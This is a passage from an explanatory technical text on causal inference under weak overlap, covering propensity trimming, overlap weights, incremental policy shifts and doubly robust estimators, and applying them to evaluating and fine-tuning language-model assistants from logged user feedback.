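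The choice of limit can matter a lot. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) compares medical spending by White and Hispanic adults in the United States after adjusting for differences in health and circumstances. The comparison is descriptive, but the weighting problem is the same. The estimated gap was $512 with full weights, $1,012 with propensities truncated at 0.05 and 0.95, and $1,347 with propensities truncated at 0.1 and 0.9. Discarding people outside the same limits gave $1,247 and $1,166, respectively. The $512 estimate had a standard error of about $359, so part of the variation is noise from the largest weights. Even so, an analyst could have reported almost any of these estimates and defended the choice of limit.

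Li and colleagues propose avoiding the cut-off by weighting each patient by the probability of being in the *other* group, which is 1 − e for treated patients and e for untreated ones. These "overlap weights" belong to a family in which the analyst chooses a function h(x) for how much each kind of patient should count, then weights treated patients by h/e and untreated ones by h/(1 − e). Both groups then represent the same population, a property that truncation destroys.

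| Population | h(x) | Weight if treated | Weight if untreated | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1 | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | +7.0 |
| Patients like those treated | e | 1 | e/(1 − e) | +9.9 |
| Trimmed | 1 if e is between 0.1 and 0.9, otherwise 0 | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | +10.0 |
| Overlap | e(1 − e) | 1 − e | e | +9.7 |

No overlap weight can exceed 1, and if outcomes are equally noisy for all patients, no other choice of h gives a smaller variance in large samples. When Li and colleagues compared White and Asian adults, full weighting gave one woman with an extremely high body mass index almost a third of the total weight of 1,522 Asian respondents. The largest overlap weight was less than 0.1% of the total.

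They also reanalysed records of 5,735 critically ill patients, of whom 2,184 had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart to measure heart function. Full weighting suggested that the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 5.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. Overlap weights gave an estimate of 6.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3. Full weighting would need more than three times as many patients to match that precision.

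The overlap population consists mainly of patients whom doctors might well have treated either way. Li and colleagues argue that research is often most needed on these patients, because clinical opinion is divided. That is a good reason to use this population when a study is meant to inform close decisions. But the population has no sharp boundary. In the example, a frail patient counts about 8 per cent as much as an ordinary one, so a doctor who reads that the effect is +9.7 points cannot easily tell whether it applies to a particular patient.

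### Extrapolating with an outcome model

A statistician who insists on the original population can fit a model that predicts outcomes from the patient's characteristics and the treatment. If μ̂(1, x) and μ̂(0, x) are its predictions with and without treatment, the estimated effect is

average over all patients of μ̂(1, x) − μ̂(0, x)

The model produces a prediction for every patient, including those unlike anyone who got the treatment. The accuracy of those patients' predictions depends on the model's assumptions. A regression that lets the recovery rate vary with frailty, but assumes the treatment has the same effect on everyone, estimates the effect in the example at +9.7 points. This equals the overlap-weighted estimate, because the regression gives the most weight to groups in which both options are common. Unlike overlap weighting, the regression also applies this estimate to frail patients,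 for whom the true effect is −20 points.

A model that allowed a separate effect for frail patients would recover the correct average with unlimited data. In the actual sample, that part of the estimate would rest on two people, and the standard error of their recovery rate alone is 32 percentage points. Bonvini and colleagues describe a choice between high variance and high bias, and regard the high variance of weighting as an appropriate signal of how little information the data contain. A regression can produce a narrow confidence interval from the same sparse data.

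Extrapolation is reasonable when analysts already know the shape of the relationship from other evidence, such as a well-understood response to dose. It is also safer for filling a gap within the range of the data, such as the missing stroke patients in their early seventies, than for going beyond that range. Where neither applies, an analyst can still calculate bounds on the effect, though these may be wide. Statisticians have also combined outcome models with weights in doubly robust estimators, but these need coverage just as weighting does.

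### Changing the policy instead of the population

In *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) describe all the available responses as moving away from the original question toward one that statisticians can answer with the data. One response they list keeps the same population but replaces "treat everyone" with a less extreme policy.

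Bonvini and colleagues show how close this is to trimming. Consider two policies that both treat every patient with a propensity above 0.9 and no patient with one below 0.1. The first also treats everyone in between, while the second treats none of them. Outcomes differ only for the patients that trimming would keep, but both policies apply to every patient. In the hospital example, the difference between them is 9 points averaged over all 1,000 patients, because the first policy gives the 10-point benefit to nine-tenths of them and both leave the frail patients untreated.

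A policy of this kind still has a sharp cut-off. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, suggests multiplying every patient's odds of treatment by a chosen number δ. The odds are e/(1 − e), so the new probability of treatment is

q(x) = δe(x) / (δe(x) + 1 − e(x))

With δ = 2, a propensity of 0.50 becomes 0.67 and one of 0.02 becomes 0.039. Propensities of 0 and 1 don't change, so positivity is no longer needed. The policy never uses an option that the doctors never used for that kind of patient, and it adds only a little probability to options they rarely used.

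This is much easier to estimate because the importance weights are bounded. They are δ/(δe + 1 − e) for treated patients and 1/(δe + 1 − e) for untreated ones, so when δ is above 1, no weight can exceed δ. Under "treat everyone", by comparison, each treated frail patient would have a weight of 50. The coverage coefficient is an average of the weights, so it can't exceed δ either. Doubling the odds therefore leaves an effective sample size of roughly half the records or more, however small some propensities are.

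In the example, doubling the odds of treatment would raise the overall recovery rate from 63.5 to 64.9 per cent. This estimate covers all the patients and assumes a modest expansion of treatment that follows doctors' existing habits. It could approximate what would happen if the hospital made the drug cheaper or easier to prescribe. The treatment's harm to frail patients doesn't show up in the estimate, because hardly any of them would get it. Kennedy accepts that such effects are "more descriptive than prescriptive", since they show how outcomes would change as treatment became more common but usually not whom to treat.

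The gain is larger when doctors decide repeatedly. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 possible sequences of treatment. Kennedy calculates that even a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing any of these sequences. The incremental approach needs no estimate for each sequence and yields a single curve of average outcome against δ. But the weights still multiply across decisions. With δ = 2 and ten decisions, the limit on a patient's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so longer sequences need smaller shifts.

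A policy can also make treatment more common by reducing the probability of not treating, instead of multiplying the odds of treatment. Wen, Marcus and Young (2023), in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, studied how wider use of drugs that prevent HIV infection would affect rates of other sexually transmitted infections. Their policy reduces the probability of not starting the drug by a fixed factor among people with a marker of higher risk. They argue that this is easier to explain to clinicians than a change in odds, and it allows doubly robust estimation, which Kennedy's policy does not. However, it loses the guarantee of coverage that multiplying the odds provides. If some group never starts the drug, halving the probability of not starting it raises the group's probability of treatment from 0 to 50 per cent, and the log contains no data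 on what would follow. Coverage requires, as Wen and colleagues put it, that any treatment the new policy could give must also have been possible under the old one.

The same factor can produce very different shifts on the two scales. Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance...*, followed 38,477 New Zealanders who did not attend religious services. Only 2 to 3 per cent started attending in any year, so the researchers concluded that their data could not support an estimate of what would happen if everyone did. They instead divided each person's probability of not attending by five. For someone with a 3 per cent chance of starting, this raises the chance to 81 per cent, whereas multiplying the odds of attending by five would raise it to 13 per cent. The researchers state that under their policy most non-attenders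 would begin to attend. Someone with that 3 per cent chance who did start gets a weight of about 27. The researchers' checks supported the five-fold shift but not a ten-fold one. They found small gains in sense of meaning, forgiveness and sexual satisfaction, and little change in physical health or distress. Because the shift is so large, these estimates probably depend a good deal on the outcome model.

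### Shifting a dose

When a treatment comes in amounts, giving everyone the same dose is often even less realistic than treating everyone. *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (2024) gives the example that it is hard to imagine a programme that would make everybody exercise for exactly 30 minutes. A modified treatment policy starts from the dose each person would have taken anyway and changes it by a set rule. Bulbulia and colleagues used one as a comparison for religious attendance, asking what would happen if people spent one more hour a week socialising than they did.

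If g(a | x) is the probability density of dose a among people with characteristics x, the importance weight for a policy that adds δ to every dose is

w = g(a − δ | x) / g(a | x)

Coverage now depends on whether similar people received slightly higher doses. If doses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a shift of δ gives a coverage coefficient of e raised to the power δ²/s². A shift of half a standard deviation gives 1.28, which is very good, while a shift of two standard deviations gives 55. No one received higher doses than the people at the top of the observed range, so analysts usually write the rule to leave those people's doses unchanged. The result describes a general shift in doses and doesn't identify the best dose for anyone.

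### Learning a policy without positivity

The methods so far estimate the effect of a policy that the analyst has picked. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, use Kennedy's formula to search for a good policy. They let the multiplier depend on the patient:

d(x) = δ(x)e(x) / (δ(x)e(x) + 1 − e(x))

The learner chooses the function δ(x) that gives the highest estimated average outcome. It can make treatment more likely for patients who seem to benefit and less likely for others, while propensities of 0 and 1 do not change. The method assumes no unmeasured confounding. For a policy with a fixed number of parameters, and under some conditions on its form, Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned policy and the best one of that form shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. This result is asymptotic,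 and they leave a finite-sample guarantee as an open problem.

They tested the method in a simulation with 1,000 records and two social groups. About 29 per cent of typical members of one group got the treatment, compared with about 2 per cent in the other. The learned policy had to treat both groups at nearly the same rate. Over 100 repetitions, three standard methods that assume positivity (weighting, an outcome model, and a combination of the two) found the worst policies. The new method found the best policies when it used an outcome model or a combined estimator, but its results varied widely when it used weighting alone.

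A second test used records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals, with 500 patients for learning and 2,000 for testing. The new methods again did consistently better. Zhao and colleagues had to simulate the outcomes, because where positivity fails, researchers can't tell from real records how well a policy would have worked. All the evidence for the method therefore comes from outcomes generated by a formula they wrote. The standard methods were also restricted to rules that either always or never treat a given patient, so the comparison partly measures the advantage of being allowed to treat a patient with some probability in between.

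The name "positivity-free" is accurate for propensities of exactly 0, but less so for very small ones. In the earlier example, reply C had a propensity of 0.004 and four lucky records. If the learner can set δ to 1,000, the new policy will use C for 80 per cent of requests, with a weight of 200 on each of those records. The theory requires δ to be bounded, but a bound of 1,000 satisfies that requirement. With a bound of 2, C's share of requests could rise to only 0.8 per cent. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping δ small, and the analyst has to choose the limit.

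### Sepsis and the evidence from intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), repeatedly adjusting the doses as the patient's condition changes. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues presented the "AI Clinician", a system that learned a dosing policy from the records of intensive-care patients. It became a standard example of what reinforcement learning might do in medicine. Gottesman and colleagues criticised the evidence for such policies because very few patients' records matched what the learned policy would have done.

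Suppose a policy recommends a single dose at each decision. A patient's record then counts towards a weighted estimate only if the doctor chose the recommended dose every time. If doctors agree with the policy on 80 per cent of decisions, independently each time, 3.5 per cent of records with 15 decisions will match. At 50 per cent agreement, one in 32,768 will. The median study of this type in the review by Smit and colleagues had 9,782 patients, which would leave about 344 matching records at 80 per cent agreement and most likely none at 50 per cent. Short stays are also much more likely to match than long ones, so the estimate for patients with a long illness may depend on a few people with very large weights.

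A policy that learns to improve on doctors will tend to disagree with them, and each disagreement leaves less evidence about whether the policy is right. The same problem arose with reply C, but here a policy can lose nearly all its coverage without ever recommending a very rare dose.

Smit and colleagues found 31 studies that used reinforcement learning, ten of which concerned vasopressors and fluids. Of the 26 studies with real patients, 14 evaluated the learned policy with importance weights, a model of how patients respond, or a doubly robust method. Nine reported only a "U-curve", and two reported no evaluation. A U-curve plots patients' mortality against the difference between the dose they got and the dose the policy would have recommended. The policy appears to be good if mortality is lowest where the difference is zero. However, a policy that recommended typical doses to everyone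 could produce the same curve without saving anybody, because doctors give unusually large doses to the most seriously ill patients.

Of the 79 studies in the review, 54 (68 per cent) neither mentioned positivity nor reported a check for it. Twenty reported a check, and the other five only mentioned the assumption. Studies using reinforcement learning tended to omit such assumptions more often than studies using older statistical methods. The review graded only reporting and did not test whether positivity failed, so some studies may have checked it without saying so. Still, readers of most of these papers could not tell how many patients had received anything like the recommended treatment.

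### From patients to users

A developer can trim a feedback log in the same way, by leaving out requests for which the old assistant rarely or never gave the kind of reply the new one would give. The resulting estimate is valid for the requests that remain. A clinical study can stop there because doctors still treat the patients it excluded, but an assistant in use has to do something when a request like the excluded ones arrives.

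A developer can drop difficult users only if it has somewhere else to send them. It could pass them to a person, as a customer-service system might, but it would need to know how well people handle such requests and how many they can take on. A log of the assistant's own replies may contain little information about either. The developer could instead use the new policy for well-covered requests and keep the old policy for the rest, much like the rule that Bonvini and colleagues describe. Because the log covers the old policy perfectly, the developer can estimate the value of the combination for all users. The test for poor coverage must then use only information available before the assistant replies.

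Overlap weights help determine which of two replies is better in cases where the old assistant gave both. They are less useful for predicting the effect of a launch, because real traffic will not have the same mix of cases as the weighted data.

Incremental shifts carry over most directly to assistants. An assistant that chooses at random can record its exact propensities, whereas medical researchers have to estimate them and hope that no confounder is missing. In the three-reply example, doubling the odds of reply B would raise its share from 9.6 to 17.5 per cent and the overall acceptance rate from 70.4 to 70.8 per cent. Doubling the odds of C by mistake would lower the acceptance rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. Both changes are small compared with the gain from always choosing B, which would raise the rate to 75 per cent. The developer could get most of that gain by repeating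 the step with a fresh log each time, and six doublings would bring B to 87 per cent of requests.

With free text, the size of the weights depends on whether the developer shifts the odds of individual tokens or of a *kind* of reply. Doubling the odds at every token would allow weights of up to 2²⁰⁰ for a 200-token reply. Doubling the odds of a kind of reply, such as one that asks a clarifying question, keeps the weight at 2 or less, as long as the assistant writes each kind of reply the same way as before.

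Low propensities also arise for different reasons in medicine and in an assistant's logs. When doctors almost never give a drug to frail patients, they usually have a reason, and a policy that also withholds it benefits from their judgement even if nobody wrote the reason down. An assistant may avoid a kind of reply for a good reason too, such as being trained not to state medical doses, but it may also avoid one merely because its training data contained few examples. An incremental policy preserves both kinds of avoidance, so if the old assistant never asked a clarifying question when it should have, the new one will not ask either.

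## What does doubly robust estimation protect against?

An outcome model can mispredict a new policy's outcomes, and importance weighting can make the estimate depend mostly on a few heavily weighted records. A doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. If the log covers the actions the new policy would take, the estimate approaches the policy's true value as the log grows, provided either the outcome model or the propensities are correct. This protects against modelling mistakes, but it helps much less when the log barely covers the policy.

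### From two estimators to one

Let μ̂(a, x) be the outcome model's prediction for action a in context x. Let r be the recorded reward, which is 1 if the user accepted the reply and 0 otherwise, and let w be the record's importance weight. The model alone gives the estimate

average over records of Σₐ π(a | x) · μ̂(a, x)

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, point out that developers typically fit such a model without knowing which policy they will evaluate. It may then be accurate mainly for actions that the new policy rarely takes. Weighting alone avoids this problem because it uses no model:

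average over records of w · r

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's estimate and adds the model's weighted errors on the logged actions:

average over records of [ Σₐ π(a | x) · μ̂(a, x) + w · (r − μ̂(a, x)) ]

The residual, r − μ̂(a, x), is how far the prediction was from what the user did. If the model is right, the residuals average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the weighted residuals average to the negative of the model's error under the new policy, so adding them cancels that error.

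When both are somewhat wrong, the errors multiply. Let Δ be the amount by which the model overestimates an action's reward, and let ρ be the action's true propensity divided by the propensity that the developer used. For each action in the new policy's mix, the model contributes the true reward plus Δ. The correction contributes −ρΔ on average, because the action turns up in the log ρ times as often as the weights assume. The total is the true reward plus (1 − ρ)Δ, so

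bias = average over the new policy's actions of (1 − ρ) · Δ

Suppose the model estimates reply B's acceptance rate at 0.85 when the true rate is 0.75, and the developer believes B's propensity was 0.12 when it was 0.096. The model's estimate is 0.10 too high. Weighting alone gives an estimate that is 0.15 too low, because ρ is 0.8 and the estimate is therefore only four fifths of the true rate. The doubly robust estimate is only 0.02 too high.

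The product offers less protection for rare actions, where the relative error in a propensity can be large. If the developer puts C's propensity at 0.001 when it is 0.004, ρ is 4 and the bias is three times the model's error, so the developer would do better to use the model alone. Dudík and colleagues accept that none of the three estimators is always best.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tests a related guarantee, which limits how often a policy does harm. In its simulations, the limit held when either the outcome model or the propensity model was right. When both were wrong, in settings the researchers had designed to make the guarantee fail, the policy could exceed the limit, but only moderately.

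An assistant that records its own propensities has ρ = 1, so its doubly robust estimates are unbiased however bad the outcome model is. The model is still useful because it reduces the variance. Lower variance is often the main benefit for an assistant, whereas medical researchers also need the protection against bias.

### From missing data to logged decisions

The method has roots in survey sampling and research on missing data. In 1994, James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao studied how to fit a regression when some people's records lack some of the variables. An analyst can weight the complete records more heavily to stand in for the incomplete ones, and add a model-based term that uses the data the incomplete ones do contain. A log of decisions has the same structure because the rewards of the actions not taken are missing.

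Miroslav Dudík, John Langford and Lihong Li applied the idea to such logs in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). Susan Athey and Stefan Wager later used doubly robust estimates to choose treatment rules from a restricted class, such as short decision trees. They showed that the loss from choosing the wrong rule can shrink in proportion to 1/√n even when the analyst has to estimate the propensities.

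Dudík and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on nine public classification datasets, each with 4 to 26 categories. They simulated a log by choosing a category at random for each example and hiding whether any other category would have been correct. Because the full datasets included the correct categories, they could compare each estimate with the policy's true value. Over 500 repetitions, a simple linear model alone was badly biased. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had lower variance. When they used the estimates to train new classifiers, the doubly robust estimates gave better results than weighting on every dataset.

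Coverage in these tests was about as good as it can be in a log. The random policy chose every category equally often, so no importance weight could exceed 26. The results are good evidence that the model helps when the log contains plenty of relevant records, but they don't show whether it helps when a weight reaches 250.

### Four records of reply C

Take the policy "always C" from the three-reply example, and suppose the outcome model predicts an acceptance rate of 0.5 for C. Each of the four logged uses has a weight of 250 and a residual of 0.5. The estimate is

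0.5 + (4 · 250 · 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

This is the same overestimate as before, so a learner that compares the doubly robust estimates of A, B and C would still choose C. The log happens to contain C exactly as often as its propensity implies, so the model's prediction cancels out and the estimate is 1.0 whatever the model predicts. With six uses of C, all accepted, the same model would have given an estimate of 1.25, which is impossible for an acceptance rate. With no uses, which happens in about 2 per cent of logs of this size, the estimate would have been the model's prediction of 0.5.

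The table compares the estimators for "always C", whose true value is 0.40. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. The estimator in the last row caps the weights at 50.

| Estimator | Estimate from this log | Average over many logs | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, predicting 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Weighting alone | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
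| Doubly robust | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Doubly robust, weights limited to 50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The doubly robust estimate is right on average, but a developer has only one log, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.250. Even a model that predicted exactly 0.40 would only reduce this to 0.245, because most of the variation comes from the users, 40 per cent of whom accept C, and four reactions are too few to average it out.

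A developer can also hide the problem by accident by fitting the outcome model to the same four records. The model then predicts an acceptance rate of 1.0 for C, so all four residuals are zero, and so is any standard error calculated from them. Dudík and colleagues therefore assume that the model comes from separate data, such as one half of a randomly split log, though they relaxed this in their own training tests to use all the data. Splitting this log would leave about two uses of C in each half.

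The old assistant never gave reply D, so the log has no residuals to correct the model's prediction for it. The doubly robust estimate for "always D" is therefore the model's prediction alone, however long the log is. The theory excludes such cases by assuming positivity.

### What clipping does

In machine learning, truncating the weights is called clipping. With a limit of 50, the estimate for "always C" is 0.5 + (4 · 50 · 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.6. B's weights are only 10.4, so its estimate stays at 0.75, and the learner now makes the right choice.

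A limit of 50 makes the estimate more stable because it has the same effect as pretending that C's propensity was 0.02. In the bias formula, ρ is then 0.2, so the correction removes only a fifth of the model's error. Over many logs, the estimate averages 0.48, close to the model's 0.5. Its typical error is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 of the model alone.

So the learner avoids C here mainly because the model happened to predict a low value for it. If the model had predicted 0.8, the clipped estimate would have been 0.84 and the learner would have chosen C. The standard error does not reflect this dependence on the model, since it measures only random variation. When the model predicts 0.5, the usual 95 per cent interval around the clipped estimate runs from about 0.50 to 0.70 and excludes the true value.

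Clipping is often still worthwhile, since an estimate with a modest bias may be more useful than one that could be off by 0.5 in either direction. But a developer who clips heavily is relying on the outcome model, and so should test it. The developer can also subtract a margin for uncertainty from a doubly robust estimate, though a margin based only on the standard error would not account for the bias that clipping adds.

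### Evaluating one language model with feedback on another

Bhargava and colleagues adapt these estimators to logs in which the old model produces a ranked list of responses to each prompt and people then rerank them. They judge a model by how often its top response is also people's favourite.

Straightforward weighting compares how likely the two models were to produce the whole ordered list. Seven responses can appear in 5,040 orders, so even similar models can give very different probabilities to any one order. But if people's favourite depends only on which responses they saw, the order doesn't matter. Bhargava and colleagues therefore weight by the probability of the set of responses, regardless of order, and replace the yes-or-no result with the new model's probability of putting the favourite first. If the log shows that people preferred the second of two responses, and the new model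 would have put that one first 80 per cent of the time, the record counts as 0.8. When the set always contains every available response, both models are certain to produce it, so the weight is 1.

In simulations with seven possible responses, a doubly robust estimator that used set weights was the most accurate when the reward model had the right form. Adding noise to the reward model's features made the model-only estimates less accurate than the weighting estimates, while the doubly robust estimates lost less accuracy.

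They also tested the estimators with language models, using 500 prompts from the public Nectar dataset, each with seven stored responses. Microsoft's Phi3 served as the logging policy, and the policy under evaluation was a mixture that shifted gradually from Phi3 to Meta's Llama3. When the log had three or more responses per prompt, set weighting without an outcome model gave the best estimates, followed by the doubly robust estimators. With only two responses, the outcome model alone did well. The true success rate was close to 0.5 for most prompts, so a constant guess of 0.5 was nearly right and the weights only added noise.

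This supports reusing feedback across models when both choose from a short, fixed list. In the test, the researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce the seven stored responses, rather than having it write new text, and rescaled those probabilities to sum to 1. This keeps the weights far smaller than they would be for free text. Better estimates also did not directly lead to better training. In a separate simulation, DPO was among the best training methods in every setting, and the doubly robust set estimator came second.

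### A doubly robust objective for preference fine-tuning

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply doubly robust estimation to free text and to training. In their setting, the reference model wrote both responses in each logged pair, so it is also the logging policy. They aim to maximise the probability that people prefer a response from the new policy to one from the reference model. This goal still makes sense when preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which the Bradley-Terry model rules out.

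Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the logged responses, with importance weights w₁ and w₂. Let Z be 1 if the person preferred Y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let ĝ(y, y′) be a preference model's estimate of the probability that people prefer y to y′. Each logged pair contributes

½ · [ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂)] + ½ · (w₁ − w₂) · [Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)]

where the first part averages over fresh responses y from the new policy. That part is the model-only estimate. The rest corrects it, using the one comparison that a person made.

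Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write Y₁ and half as likely to write Y₂, and the preference model gives Y₁ a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the person chose Y₁, the correction is ½ · 1.5 · 0.4, or +0.30. If the person chose Y₂, it is −0.45. If 60 per cent of people do prefer Y₁, the corrections average zero. The correction is always zero if the new policy changes the probability of both responses by the same factor, since the person's choice then gives no evidence of whether the change was an improvement.

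Xu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this estimator is, up to constants in all but the first term,

V/n + E_g/n + E_π/n + E_g² · E_π²

where n is the number of pairs, E_g is the typical error of the preference model and E_π is the typical relative error of the propensities. V/n is the smallest error that any estimator of a broad class can achieve. As n grows, only the product of the two errors remains, and it vanishes if either is zero.

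The result for training has the same structure. Leaving aside terms for the size of the log and the strength of the KL penalty, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to E_g · E_π. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, this bound can be compared with similar ones for two standard methods. The bound for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains against a fitted reward model, grows with the reward model's error, and the bound for DPO grows with the error in the reference model's probabilities. If both errors are 0.1, their product is 0.01. But these are upper limits with unknown constants, so a smaller bound does not guarantee a better policy.

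*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), part of a line of work that leaves the form of the link between rewards and choices open, describes the requirement as either a full pairwise preference model or the reference policy being correct. The word "full" matters because a model that is accurate on logged pairs may still be wrong about the new responses it will have to score during training. If another system wrote the logged responses, the developer also has to estimate the propensities, for instance by fine-tuning a model to imitate those responses.

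Both theorems assume that the importance weights have an upper limit. Xu and colleagues treat this limit as a constant, so it doesn't appear in the formulas, but V depends on the squared difference between w₁ and w₂, which can be very large for long responses. For training, the limit must also hold for every policy the learner might choose. A log of free text can hardly meet this condition, which is called all-policy coverage.

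### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator in a setting where the true preferences were known. They trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using the IMDb dataset, and used an automatic sentiment classifier instead of human judges. The trained policy beat the reference model 68.1 per cent of the time. They then estimated this figure from logged pairs, sometimes replacing the preference model with random numbers, the propensities with those of a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. Over 500 simulations, when the preference model and the propensities were both wrong, the error was large and stopped shrinking after about 800 pairs. It was much smaller when either was right, and close to zero with 1,500 pairs when both were right.

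They repeated the test with a model of 7 billion parameters. Taking square roots of the reported mean squared errors gives the typical error of an estimated win rate:

| Correct parts | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Propensities only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Preference model only | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
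| Neither | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With only the propensities correct, the error levels off at 0.13, although the theory predicts that it should keep shrinking. It probably stops shrinking because the researchers clipped the weights at 100, which leaves part of the preference model's error in place. If the larger model's true win rate was also near 0.68, always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of only 0.18. Correct propensities alone therefore did little to make up for a useless preference model, even with a policy trained from the same reference model.

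The training experiments used two public datasets of human preferences, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and Anthropic's HH (dialogues judged for helpfulness and harmlessness). A GPT-4o-based judge compared the results. On TL;DR, the doubly robust method clearly beat PPO and DPO. It also beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5 per cent against ORPO to 98.5 per cent against IPO.

The results on HH were closer. With a Bradley-Terry preference model, the method won 57 per cent of comparisons with PPO and roughly tied with DPO. With a more general preference model, it did best. On instructions outside the dataset, it did about as well as three DPO variants that allow for mislabelled preferences, and better than the other methods tested.

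These are good results, but it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from double robustness. Part of it could come from the method sampling new responses during training and scoring them with a preference model, whereas DPO learns only from the logged pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness on TL;DR to a reference model that did not match the logged summaries. This is plausible, but it does not explain why PPO also lost, since by their analysis PPO does not depend on that match.

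The training method also limits the correction severely. It restricts importance weights to between 0.04 and 2.5 and keeps a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04. The summaries could be up to 128 tokens long, and at that length a weight reaches 2.5 once the policy has raised the probability of each token by an average of 0.7 per cent. Beyond that point, the correction removes less and less of the preference model's error. For a response with a true weight of 250, the limit leaves 1 per cent of the correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even with clipping, high variance may remain a concern when the new policy is far from the reference model.

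### When the weights add only noise

Generating text costs less than having people judge it. A developer who can run the new policy can therefore collect its responses and score them with an automatic judge whose scores have been adjusted to match a small set of trusted labels. This method uses only an outcome model, applied to actions the new policy actually took. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared this method with weighting and doubly robust estimation for five policies, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. They used GPT-5's judgements as the trusted labels.

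The doubly robust estimator ordered pairs of policies correctly 94.1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than scoring the new responses directly (94.4 per cent), although it had been expected to do best. Weighting alone was right 47 per cent of the time, no better than chance, even after an adjustment that raised the effective sample size from under 1 per cent of the log to over 80 per cent. The adjustment evened out the weights but added no relevant records.

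Landesberg and Narayan explain this with a lower limit on the standard error of weighted estimates. Choose some set of responses typical of the new policy. If the new policy produces them with probability α and the old one with probability β, then

standard error ≥ σ · α / √(β · n)

where σ is the smallest amount of noise in people's reactions to those responses. The full limit is higher still if the two policies differ in how often they produce each response within the set. For "always C", α is 1, β is 0.004 and σ is about 0.49, which gives 0.245. This is exactly the standard error that remained with a perfect outcome model. Evening out the weights leaves β unchanged, so it cannot lower the limit.

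They define typical responses as the 90 per cent with the highest average log-probability per token under the new policy, and measure coverage as the share of logged responses in that range. Coverage was 19 to 49 per cent for policies that differed meaningfully from the old one. They recommend at least 70 per cent before relying on logged data, and only near-copies of the old policy met that threshold. Calculating the propensities was also a problem. A copy of the old policy should have had weights of 1 throughout and an effective sample size of 100 per cent, but its measured effective sample size was 26 per cent.

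Scoring new responses directly can also fail, because the automatic judge may be wrong about a new kind of response. One of the five policies was deliberately unhelpful, and the adjusted scores overrated it by 0.31. The researchers detected this error with a small number of trusted labels on that policy's own responses, which the old log could not have supplied.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes how doubly robust estimates fail when overlap is weak. In a typical log, nearly all the weights are close to zero, so the correction disappears and the estimate keeps the model's error. Occasionally a log contains a record with a huge weight, which makes the estimate wildly inaccurate. If C's propensity were 0.0004, for example, about two-thirds of logs with 1,000 records would contain no use of C, and the estimate would equal the model's prediction of 0.5. A log with a single use would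 give an estimate of 1.75 if the user accepted the reply and −0.75 if not.

Their method replaces the importance weights with weights based on similarity. It represents each prompt and response as an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. It then chooses the weights that make the collection of old responses resemble the new ones as closely as possible, and uses them to average the residuals. This requires no propensities, so it also works for models whose developers do not reveal token probabilities.

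Xiang and colleagues tested the new method by estimating how often people preferred a model's responses to those of other models. On Chatbot Arena data, with a panel of small models as judges, its average error for GPT-4 was 0.049, compared with 0.088 for a standard doubly robust estimator. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 0.010 and 0.065. Giving every residual the same weight produced an error of 0.086 for GPT-4, so the standard estimator's weights made almost no difference. With a simple word-count representation and a majority vote among the judges, however, the standard estimator was slightly more accurate for GPT-4, with an error of 0.105 compared with 0.114. The token probabilities were unavailable in these tests, so the standard estimator used weights from a classifier, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

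Matching by similarity relaxes the coverage requirement but doesn't remove it. The log must still contain old responses close to each kind of new response, and the judges' errors must be similar on similar texts. Close matches become harder to find as texts vary in more ways. If responses vary along five independent dimensions, the guaranteed limit on the error from imperfect matches shrinks with the fifth root of the number of labelled records, so halving it takes 32 times as many records. If nothing in the log resembles reply D, the method will correct the prediction for D using the judges' errors on dissimilar replies.

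## How does choosing by a lower confidence bound work?

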